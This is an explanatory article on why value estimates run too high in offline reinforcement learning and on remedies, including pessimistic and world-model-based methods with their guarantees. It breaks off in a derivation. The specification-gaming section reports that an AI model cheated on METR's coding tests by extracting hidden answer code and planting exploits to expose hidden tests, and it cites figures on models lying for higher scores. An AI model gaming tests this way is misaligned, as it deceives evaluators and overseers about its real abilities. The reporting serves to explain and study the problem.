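# Overestimated values in offline reinforcement learning, and remedies based on a learned world model

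## Offline learning, value estimates and specification gaming

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying out actions itself. The records may be a hospital's treatment histories, the logs of a fleet of robots or a shop's conversations with its customers. The program must use them to estimate how well each course of action would turn out, including those nobody took. These estimates tend to be too high, and a program that acts on them will favour the actions it has overestimated. One family of remedies ties the estimates to a learned model of the environment. These failures also matter for AI safety because they can look from the outside like specification gaming, in which a program satisfies its objective as written but not as its designers intended.

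### States, rewards and values

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An *agent* observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward* and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor* γ, which is usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

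A hypothetical delivery robot works in an office building. Its state is its position and load, its actions are moving and handing over parcels, and its designers have programmed a reward of one point each time its scanner registers a parcel at a door.

To choose well, the robot needs to know more than the next reward. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that many newcomers to the field start from, give the standard relation between one Q-value and the next, the Bellman equation:

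$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* and *a* are the present state and action, *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action that the policy π takes there, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible next states and actions. The agent can learn Q-values from this equation by starting with arbitrary ones, then repeatedly computing the right-hand side and moving the left-hand side towards it. If it can do this exactly for every state and action, the estimates converge on the policy's true Q-values. Q-learning, a widely used variant, instead aims at the best possible policy, so it replaces the average over next actions with the highest Q-value available in the next state.

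For example, the robot's log records that in the hall it handed over a parcel and drove on, received a reward of 1, and reached the landing. The current Q-value for that action in the hall is 4. On the landing, the robot can take the lift, which has a Q-value of 5, or the stairs, which have a Q-value of 10. Q-learning uses the higher value, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A step size of 0.5 moves the old value halfway to the target, from 4 to 7.

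Using another estimate in the target is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the robot learn about the hall without finishing every delivery round, but errors in one estimate also spread to others. Suppose that no robot in the log ever took the stairs. Their value of 10 is then an extrapolation by the neural network that stores the Q-values. If the robot would actually tumble and never scan another parcel, the stairs are worth 0, the lift is the best option, and the target should have been 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The hall's value would then have moved to 4.75 instead of 7. The next round of updates spreads this overestimate to whatever leads to the hall.

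A robot that learns by trial and error soon corrects an overestimated value. If it overestimates the value of going to the stairs, it goes there, falls, and lowers its estimate, though the fall may damage it. A robot that learns offline can't try the action while it learns, so the estimate stays too high. Errors in the values it learns also tend to be overestimates, because taking the highest of several uncertain estimates favours those that are too high.

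### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline setting, the agent trains only on a static dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It doesn't interact with the real environment until training is over. The *behaviour policy* is whatever policy collected the data, which could be a physician, a human driver, an older controller, or a mixture that nobody can reconstruct. Many standard algorithms can run offline without modification, though the results may be poor. For example, Levine and colleagues describe filling a Q-learning agent's memory with the dataset and setting the number of new trials to zero.

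Offline learning is useful where learning by trial and error would be dangerous or time-consuming. Medicine is the clearest example. The actions are tests and treatments, and the observations are symptoms and results. Training a policy by trial and error on patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals already have records of what physicians did and what followed. The same objection applies to driving. In robotics, the problem is more often the amount of practice required. A robot that is to cook in many different homes needs an enormous amount for each dish, and stored data from old tasks could reduce it. Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot might learn to make a soup of onions and carrots from its records of making an onion soup with meat and a carrot soup with cucumber. The problem is milder for conversational agents, where each new trial takes up a person's time.

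Offline learning is prone to *distribution shift*. A learned function is reliable, at best, on inputs like those it was trained on. An offline agent that only copied the behaviour policy would stay among such inputs, but the goal is usually to outperform that policy, which requires acting differently. The new policy then reaches states that are rare in the data and chooses *out-of-data actions*, such as the stairs, which the dataset rarely or never contains for the state in question. Searching for the highest value makes this worse because it steers the policy towards actions that the network overrates.

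A result on imitation learning indicates how much harm unfamiliar states can do. Levine and colleagues consider a learner whose dataset gives the best action for every recorded state. The trained policy errs with some small probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over a task of *H* steps, the best possible upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with *H*²ε. If the learner can also run its own policy and obtain the best actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only with *H*ε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a task of 100 steps, and ignoring a constant that both bounds share, the bound is one mistake with the fresh data and 100 without it. The latter guarantees nothing, since the task has only 100 steps. The bounds differ because one mistake can lead the policy into an unfamiliar state, where the 1 per cent error rate no longer applies and the policy may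 keep making mistakes until the task ends. Offline reinforcement learning is usually harder than this, because its data show what somebody did rather than what would have been best.

The simplest defence is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. This bounds the shift, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on its data. Another defence is *pessimism*, in which the algorithm lowers the estimated reward or value wherever the data give little support. Neither defence needs a model of the environment, though pessimism is easy to combine with one.

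### World models and rollouts

A *world model* is a learned model of the environment. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state or a probability distribution over next states. In most of the methods relevant here, it also predicts the reward, because simulated experience without rewards is of little use for training values. The model trains on the same log as the other learned components, with a recorded state and action as the input and the recorded outcome as the target.

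An agent can use such a model to plan at the moment of acting, by comparing the predicted results of candidate sequences of actions. It can also use the model to generate artificial data, which is the more important use for value estimates. Generating this data starts from a state, often one in the dataset. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the reward and the next state, and the process repeats from the predicted state for a chosen number of steps. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*. The algorithm adds the simulated transitions to the recorded ones and trains the Q-values on both. Dyna, an algorithm from 1991, already combined Q-learning with one-step predictions from states that the agent had visited.

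A world model has a clear advantage over a Q-value in that its training targets are observed outcomes, whereas a Q-value's targets include another estimate. It therefore seems reasonable to hope that a model will extrapolate more reliably. But the model is still fitted to the behaviour policy's data, and Levine and colleagues list models, along with policies and value functions, among the things that distribution shift can degrade. If no robot in the log took the stairs, the log contains no falls there either, and the model may predict that a robot would descend smoothly and scan a parcel at the bottom.

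Rollouts also feed the model's predictions back in as inputs, so errors accumulate. If a model has a one-in-fifty chance of a serious error at each step, independently of the other steps, only about 36 per cent of fifty-step rollouts will finish without one. A policy trained on such rollouts can learn *model exploitation*, behaviour that looks good only because the world model is wrong.

### Specification gaming

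The discussion so far has assumed that the reward is correct. The robot's designers want parcels to reach the right people (the *intended reward*), but they programmed a reward of one point per scan (the *coded reward*). A robot that scans the same parcel at the same door all afternoon earns a high coded reward but delivers nothing. Scoring well on the coded reward while doing badly on the intended one is called *specification gaming* or, in many papers, reward hacking.

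The standard example of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the agent to follow the course, but the game also awarded points for other things, and the trained boat collected them by spinning in circles while on fire. The circling did earn those points, so no estimate was wrong.

A 2026 case shows how much a test result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested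 on the same agent set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule, Sol's horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Throwing out the affected attempts gives 71 hours, but it also leaves several informative long tasks with no data, and the interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks may also influence how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of Sol. (OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

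The behaviour is much more common in some models than in others. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8 per cent of test scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are secondhand, come from one company's tests, and give little information about the causes.

Sol is relevant here only as an example of a score that stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. As far as public accounts show, such agents did not acquire their skills through offline value learning with a world model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits many of the reasoning gains of recent AI models to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for results that can be checked, and notes that this training can lead to reward hacking.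 A remedy for overestimated values will therefore not necessarily stop a language model from stealing an answer key.

### Three faults

The robot can therefore fail in three ways that an onlooker might easily confuse. It may drive toward the stairs because its Q-value for them is a bad extrapolation, or because its world model wrongly predicts a safe descent. It may also stay in the hall and scan one parcel a thousand times, with accurate Q-values and an accurate model.

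| Fault | What is wrong | What would reveal it | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The Q-value differs from the return that the policy would really obtain | Running the policy and comparing its discounted return with the estimate | Data on the action in question, or pessimism about it |
| Model | The predicted next state or reward differs from what the environment would produce | Taking the same action in the real environment and comparing the outcomes | Data from the poorly predicted region, or rollouts that stay out of it |
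| Reward | The coded reward differs from the intended one | Judging the outcomes by something other than the coded reward | A different reward, or human judgement of the outcomes |

Two of these tests require running something in the real environment, which the offline setting rules out during training. Researchers avoid this problem by using simulated tasks, where they can withhold the simulator from the agent until the final test. A hospital has no such simulator, and the world model cannot replace one. If the model is faulty, Q-values that agree with the returns of its rollouts only contain the same mistake.

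The reward row needs particular care because a world model usually includes a reward predictor. Better data can correct a model error, such as the predictor misjudging how many points the scanner will award. But if the designers assigned points to the wrong behavior, even a perfect predictor will reproduce their mistake, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

Of the three faults, a learned model seems most likely to help with wrong values, provided that it is more accurate than the Q-values it is supposed to correct. Using a learned model also introduces the possibility of another of the faults, a wrong model. It is hard to see how a learned model would help directly with a wrong reward, but it might help indirectly if pessimism keeps the agent close to its data. The agent will then have trouble finding a way to exploit the reward that no robot in the log ever used, but it will have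 the same trouble finding a better delivery route than those in the log.

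## Mathematical analysis of why value estimates run too high

A neural network that fits its data imperfectly can be expected to rate some actions too high and others too low. These errors do not cancel, because the search for the highest value tends to select actions that are rated too high. Bootstrapping and a fixed dataset then make the resulting bias worse.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

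Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0. Each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so each is right on average. But Q-learning's target uses the highest of the ten estimates, which averages about 1.54σ. The agent therefore overestimates the state's value by about 1.54σ on average. This *maximisation bias* is about 0.56σ with two actions and 2.51σ with a hundred.

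The same holds for any number of actions and any errors that average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \;=\; \max_a Q(s,a)$$

The highest estimate *Q̂* is never lower than the estimate for the truly best action, and that estimate equals the action's true value *Q* on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best action's true value. The two are equal if one action is so much better than the rest that noise never gives another action the highest estimate, or if all the estimates share the same error. The bias is therefore largest where the actions are close in value and their errors differ.

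The standard references for this bias are a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz on function approximation in reinforcement learning and van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), which also proposed a countermeasure. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of Q-values, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate that action's value for the target. In the ten-action example, the action with the highest estimate in the first set has an average estimate of 0 in the second, so the bias disappears. If the true values differ, the method sometimes picks an inferior action, which makes the target a little too low. The method removes the bias only to the extent that the two sets have independent errors, which matters a good deal offline.

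Many tasks have continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, so a program can't find the best action by listing them all. *Actor-critic* methods train a second network, the actor, to output actions that the Q-network, the critic, rates highly. Training the actor is also a search for a maximum, so it finds overrated actions in the same way. A common safeguard is to train two critics and use the lower of their two values in the target. In the ten-action example, if the actor picks the action the first critic rates highest and the errors are independent, the lower value averages about −0.05σ. A slight underestimate is usually safer than an overestimate, because training moves the actor away from underrated actions and toward overrated ones.

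### Bootstrapping adds the errors up

A bias of 1.54σ sounds tolerable if σ is small. But each target contains the value of the next state, which was itself the product of a biased target. Suppose that taking the maximum adds the same bias *b* in every state and at every round of updates, and that the Q-values start out correct. After one round every Q-value is γ*b* too high. In the next round the targets include values that are already γ*b* too high, plus a fresh *b*, so the error grows to γ*b* + γ²*b*. In the limit it is

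$$\gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \gamma^3 b + \dots \;=\; \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 9*b* for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99*b* for 0.99. With ten equal actions and γ at 0.99, that makes about 152σ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 100, and a noise level of only 0.1 then inflates every estimate by about 15. The growth is slow. Half of it takes 69 rounds, so a short training run may look healthy.

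A constant bias is a simplification. In a real task *b* varies from state to state, and tasks that end after a few steps cut the sum short. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give a version without that assumption. Let ζ*ₖ* be the absolute error of a Q-value after round *k*, and δ*ₖ* the error that the network makes in fitting its target in that round. Then

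$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\leq\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Each round discounts the old errors and adds new ones. The inequality limits the size of the error but not its sign, so the maximisation step is needed to explain why the estimates end up too high. Errors are likely to be a problem on unrecorded actions, because training directly reduces δ only on recorded ones, while the maximum is taken over both.

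### A fixed dataset removes the correction

Both effects also occur in ordinary trial-and-error learning, where the agent corrects them by trying the actions it overrates. Overestimation may even help there, since it leads the agent to explore places it knows little about. An offline agent can't correct its estimates this way, and logging more of the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. For example, a thousand more rounds by robots that take the lift will improve the value estimate for the lift but not the one for the stairs.

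Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a learner gives to unfamiliar state-action pairs. They attribute it to several related causes. If the data contain nothing similar to an action, its estimated value can be arbitrarily bad. If outcomes depend on chance, the recorded frequencies may differ from the true probabilities. Training also weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so a network may give poor estimates for the actions the new policy prefers, even if the dataset includes them.

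For environments small enough that a table can hold every Q-value, they derive the error exactly. Let ε be the true value of an action under a policy π minus the value computed from the data, *p* the true probability of the next state, and *p_B* its frequency in the dataset. Then

$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(p-p_B\big)\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_B(s',a')\Big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\varepsilon(s',a')$$

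The first part is the error from this step, and the second is the discounted error inherited from later steps. Suppose the delivery robot's lift really reaches the right floor nine times in ten, and arriving is worth 10 and failing 0. If all ten rides in the log succeeded, the first part is (0.9 − 1) × 10 = −1, so the estimate is 1 too high. If two of the ten failed, the estimate is 1 too low. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error is not necessarily biased upwards, but that maximisation can turn it into a persistent overestimate.

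If outcomes don't depend on chance, one record of an action in a given state is enough to determine its outcome. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in this case the error is zero for all possible rewards exactly when the policy uses only combinations of state and action that appear in the data. If the values are stored in a table, an unrecorded action keeps its initial value, so setting that value low would keep the agent from choosing the action. This doesn't work with a neural network, which computes the values of unrecorded actions from those of recorded ones.

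A small example from the same paper shows that this can go wrong without any noise. There are two states, *A* and *B*, and two actions, *x* and *y*. Taking *x* in *A* earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The log contains only optimal behaviour, which is to take *x* in *A*, leading to *B*, and then *y* in *B*, leading back to *A*. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, values an action in any state by averaging over the stored examples of that action. With γ = 0.9, it assigns 5.26 to *x* and 4.74 to *y*, which is correct for the logged pairs, *x* in *A* and *y* in *B*. But there is only one example of each action, so the method also assigns 5.26 to *x* in *B*. It therefore keeps picking *x* in *B*, which earns nothing.

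The main experiment in Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, and DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method. They trained an agent offline on three datasets:

- the million steps that another DDPG agent had experienced during its own training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety;
- the experience of a second DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, with both agents drawing on the same stored data throughout;
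- a million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. On the expert's data, it soon began to prefer actions the expert would not have taken, its estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn.

The simultaneous training is the most informative of the three. The two agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, and differed only in their random starting points and in which of them chose the actions. Yet a large gap appeared between them in every trial, and the acting agent's estimates stayed stable. The algorithm and the quality of the data are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The obvious remaining explanation is that only the acting agent could test its own overestimates.

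Data that cover every action do less damage, as we would expect if missing actions cause the overestimation. On two toy problems, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned successfully offline from just 5,000 steps of entirely random behaviour. Kumar and colleagues report that an unmodified actor-critic method often does well on random data, where every action is equally likely, but fails on near-optimal data, which contain no mistakes to learn from.

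### Why neural networks can make the error grow without limit

A total of 99*b* is large but finite, whereas some of the estimates in these experiments diverged. The calculation assumed that *b* stays fixed, but in a neural network it may grow along with the values.

Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) describe a feedback loop in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*. When the network overrates an action that isn't in the dataset, the training target for a recorded action rises. Training then raises the recorded action's value. Because neural networks are smooth, meaning that similar inputs produce similar outputs, the unrecorded action's value may rise too, which raises the target again. They prove that gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, can send the values to infinity under these conditions.

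A textbook-style example illustrates the loop. The whole network is one adjustable number, *w*. It assigns the value *w* to a recorded action and 2*w* to an unrecorded action in the next state. The next state also has a familiar action that ends the task and is known to be worth 0. All rewards are 0, so every true value is 0. In this example, *w* starts at 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the step size is 0.5. The unrecorded action looks best, at 0.2, so the target is 0.18 and *w* moves to 0.14. Each update multiplies *w* by 1.4, so after 20 updates it is about 84.

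If *w* starts at −0.1 instead, the unrecorded action looks bad, so Q-learning picks the recorded one. The target is then 0, and *w* halves with every update until the error is close to zero. Negative errors therefore shrink while positive errors can grow, although the network handles both the same way. The runaway growth occurs if the unrecorded action's value rises by more than 1/γ for each unit that the recorded action's value rises. This means it has to rise 11 per cent more than the recorded value when γ is 0.9, but only about 1 per cent more when γ is 0.99.

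Kumar and colleagues use the term *bootstrapping error* for the error that enters when a target uses an action from outside the data and then accumulates over successive updates. The term overlaps heavily with the older "extrapolation error", but refers mainly to how the error spreads rather than to the wrong value itself. Their key experiment trained soft actor-critic, another standard method, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative, yet the Q-values were so large that even their logarithms were large positive numbers. Increasing the number of training samples did not close this gap, which suggests that the cause was not overfitting, where a network memorises too small a dataset and more data usually helps.

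Double Q-learning doesn't solve the problem either. Gulcehre and colleagues trained double DQN, its neural-network version, on recorded play from nine Atari games, then ran the trained agents to compare the predicted returns with those obtained. Double DQN overestimated severely, and more so as the dataset shrank. A method that takes no maximum during training overestimated far less at every dataset size. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that extrapolation matters more than ordinary maximisation bias offline. This seems right, probably because double Q-learning assumes that its two networks make independent errors. Two networks of the same design trained on the same log have no data on the same actions, so they may well extrapolate in the same direction, and then neither will correct the other's error.

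Overestimation doesn't always ruin the policy. Adding 50 to the value of every action in a state changes no decision. The harmful errors are those that change the ranking of the actions. On the full Atari dataset, double DQN scored about as well as the method with the much lower estimates, and it fell clearly behind only on the smaller subsets. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the best-performing algorithms also had stable value estimates across a set of Atari tasks with data from a single behaviour policy. That fits the account above, though a correlation across algorithms can't establish the direction of causation.

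### A restatement from 2026

Later work has mostly taken this explanation over. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, include a fresh derivation of the error. It has almost the same form as the 2018 equation: a mismatch between true and recorded transition probabilities, plus the discounted error of the next step. The main change is that they subtract the estimate from the value of the best possible policy, where Fujimoto and colleagues subtracted it from the true value of the policy under evaluation. This adds a term for the difference between the two policies. (It also has a term for the mismatch in rewards, but that term is always zero as written, because the reward in their formula doesn't depend on the next state.)

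Measuring error against the best policy's value makes it less useful as a measure of overestimation. If a policy's action is truly worth 3 and the best policy would get 10 from the same state, an exactly correct estimate has an error of 7, while an estimate that is 4 too high has an error of only 3. The derivation therefore can't show that estimates run too high, and the paper relies on earlier work for that step. The paper also includes a simulation in which a straight-line fit gets closer to the truth as observations increase. This illustrates why unfamiliar actions have uncertain values, but it involves no bootstrapping.

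The paper adds a remedy, but nothing of substance to the 2018 and 2019 account of the mechanism. The remedy computes a cautious value from two critics, as their average minus half the gap between them, and shifts the policy's action slightly in the direction that increases this value. The cautious value equals the lower of the two critics' values, which was already in use, and Kumar and colleagues had already trained a policy to maximise the minimum of several critics. The new part is the small shift, which yields a second, more cautious policy whose actions go into the targets.

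### Remedies that need no model

Because overestimation starts with unrecorded actions, the most direct remedy is to keep the policy near the behaviour policy. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed along with their diagnosis, trains a generative network to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, this network proposes ten candidate actions, a second network can adjust each one within a narrow range, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ ranges from pure imitation, with one candidate and no adjustment, to ordinary Q-learning, with unlimited candidates and adjustments. On the expert's Hopper data, widening the adjustment range made the values less stable and the performance worse, as the diagnosis predicts.

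Staying close has a price, which Kumar and colleagues spell out. Imagine a behaviour policy that picks each of ten actions equally often. A policy that must resemble it will also act almost at random, even though the data are ample to identify the best of the ten. Their own method, BEAR, restricts only which actions the policy may take, and not how often. It rules out any action that the behaviour policy would choose with a probability below some threshold and leaves the rest open. They also prove a bound on how far the learned values can end up from the best possible ones. Apart from constant factors, it is the sum of two terms:

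$$\frac{C\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

Here δ is the average fitting error, *C* measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the recorded states, and α measures what the agent loses because the best policy may not be permitted. A looser threshold raises *C* and lowers α. *C* is at least 1 and can be infinite if a permitted policy can reach states that are absent from the data.

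BEAR consistently beat both BCQ and an unmodified actor-critic method when trained on a million steps of data from a half-trained policy, while BCQ often did little better than imitation. However, BEAR's performance sometimes declined over long training runs, and the method can only approximate its restriction because the behaviour policy's true probabilities are unknown. The main limitation is that no version of this remedy lets the agent discover that an action absent from the log is the best one.

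*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar and others introduced in 2020, leaves the policy free and lowers the values instead. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

*D* is the dataset, μ is a rule that favours actions with high current Q-values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the loss lowers the values of the actions that μ picks and raises those of the recorded actions. On the delivery robot's landing, the unrecorded stairs have a value of 10 and the recorded lift has 5. While μ picks the stairs, the penalty is 5λ and training lowers their value. Once it falls below the lift's, μ picks the lift, the two terms cancel, and the penalty no longer changes either value. Some later methods apply the same penalty to data that a world model generates.

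The penalty suppresses good actions that nobody recorded along with overrated ones. If the stairs were really a safe shortcut, CQL would still suppress them. The pessimism may also spread to actions that the data do support. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue that many pessimistic methods push the values of these actions so low that they never approach the best values achievable from the data. They were promoting a rival method, but their complaint is plausible because a network's smoothness can spread underestimates as well as overestimates. λ is also hard to set, because the surest way to compare two settings is to run both policies in the real environment.

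A third approach is to learn only from actions in the data. The method with low estimates in the Atari comparison, behaviour value estimation, does this in its simplest form. Its target uses the action that the log shows was taken next:

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{recorded}})$$

The agent learns the value of the behaviour policy. Training uses no maximum over actions and no unrecorded actions, so neither can inflate the values. The agent takes a maximum only after training, when it uses the finished Q-values to choose actions. It can still pick an unrecorded action whose value is overestimated, so Gulcehre and colleagues add a term that ranks the recorded actions from successful episodes above all others.

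However, the agent improves on its data by only one step. Suppose that turning right at a junction is always worth 5. Turning left leads to a room with two exits, one worth 10 and one worth 0, and the logged robots took the good exit only one time in five. Ignoring discounting, turning left is worth 2 under their policy, so the agent turns right. The log contains everything needed to get 10, but the agent would have to combine a left turn with a better choice of exit than the robots usually made. A version that takes the maximum value over all recorded actions in the next state would find this route. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table and outcomes are deterministic, such a method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. With camera images or joint angles, however, hardly any state occurs twice, so nearly every state has only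 one recorded action and taking the maximum makes no difference.

These remedies stop the agent from acting on a guess about an unrecorded action, but they give it no information about what that action would do. A learned model looks attractive because its predictions might be better guesses.

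## Methods that tie value estimates to a learned model, and their guarantees

The log contains no training target for the stairs, but a world model can supply one. If the model predicts a fall, the target is 0. With a step size of 0.5, two updates then lower a Q-value of 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, much as real falls would. If the model wrongly predicts a smooth descent, the same update keeps the Q-value too high. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they guard against such wrong predictions.

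### The shared procedure

Most of them build on model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an algorithm for ordinary trial-and-error learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted it to fixed datasets. It then runs as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the log to predict the next state and reward. Each network outputs a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, and training maximises the probability of the recorded outcomes. The networks start from different random weights, and together they form an *ensemble*.
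2. Generate rollouts of *k* steps with the current policy, starting from states in the dataset, and store them next to the real transitions.
3. Train the critic on batches with a fraction *f* of real transitions and the rest generated. Update the actor, and return to step 2.

The rollouts are short because prediction errors accumulate. Starting them from recorded states partly compensates for their short length, since five-step rollouts from every part of a delivery round can together cover the whole round. But the critic still has to estimate the return after the last predicted step, so the procedure doesn't eliminate bootstrapping.

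Even without pessimism, plain MBPO clearly beat soft actor-critic, the model-free method it is based on, on Yu and colleagues' first two offline tasks. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) found that a similar method without pessimism often matched the best model-free ones, but that its performance could collapse after a few hundred policy updates, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit the model.

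Many of these experiments give the algorithm the true rule for when an episode ends, for example when a walking robot falls over. Such a rule might not be available in a real application. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024) follows earlier offline work in providing the rule. When its method had to learn the rule from data instead, the summed success rate on eight maze tasks fell from 461.8 to 232.6, out of a possible 800.

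### The simulation lemma

The guarantees rest on a relation between a policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment. Write *Ĵ*(π) for the first and *J*(π) for the second, *T̂* for the model's predictions and *T* for the true dynamics. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,G(s,a),\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

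*V*^π(*s′*) is the true value of the next state under the policy. *G* is therefore the error that one wrong prediction causes if all later transitions follow the real dynamics. The weight ρ̂ measures how often the policy visits each state-action pair in the model, with a visit at step *t* counted as γ*ᵗ*. The error in the return is the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the policy's rollouts. This result is the *simulation lemma*, which Yu and colleagues call the telescoping lemma.

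The proof compares a series of hybrids in which the robot spends its first *t* steps in the model and all later steps in the real building. Raising *t* by one changes the return only by replacing one real transition with a modeled one. These changes add up to the difference between the return when every step is in the model and the return when every step is in the building.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no value can exceed 10. The robot moves from the hall to the landing and then takes the stairs, earning nothing on the way. The model predicts that the stairs always lead to a corridor worth 10. In reality, the robot falls three times in ten and earns nothing afterwards, so the next state is worth 7 on average and *G* is 10 − 7 = 3. The robot reaches the landing one step into the rollout, so the model overestimates the return from the hall by 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43. Calculating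 the returns directly gives the same difference, since the model's return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the true return is 0.81 × 7 = 5.67.

A model error does no harm if the policy never visits the affected states in the model, or if the error doesn't change the value of what follows, as with a wrong prediction about the colour of the carpet. But a learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest *Ĵ*, so it tends to select policies for which *G* happens to be positive. Model exploitation is therefore the maximisation bias of the previous section, applied to whole policies instead of single actions.

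The lemma also gives a worst case. Suppose that the model's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than ε in *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any set of outcomes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the return is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With ε at 1 per cent and γ at 0.9, the error bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is too loose to be useful. Long tasks therefore need either an extremely accurate model or a way to keep the policy where the model is accurate.

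### Penalising uncertain predictions

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimisation, lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalized. The theory requires *u* to be at least as large as the true error for every state and action. One suitable λ is γ times the largest possible value, which is 9 in the stairs example.

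The model's estimate of the probability of a fall is off by 0.3. If *u* is also 0.3, the penalty is 2.7, which lowers the value of taking the stairs from 9 to its true value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The match is exact only because a fall takes the robot from the highest possible value to the lowest. Normally the penalty is larger than the error. If the lift is worth 5, the robot still correctly takes the stairs. If *u* were 0.6, the stairs would be valued at 3.6 and the robot would take the lift.

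Given such a *u*, a policy's penalised return *J̃* never exceeds its true return. Yu and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for the policy π̂ that does best in the penalised model. For any other policy π,

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\geq\;\tilde J(\hat\pi)\;\geq\;\tilde J(\pi)\;\geq\;J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

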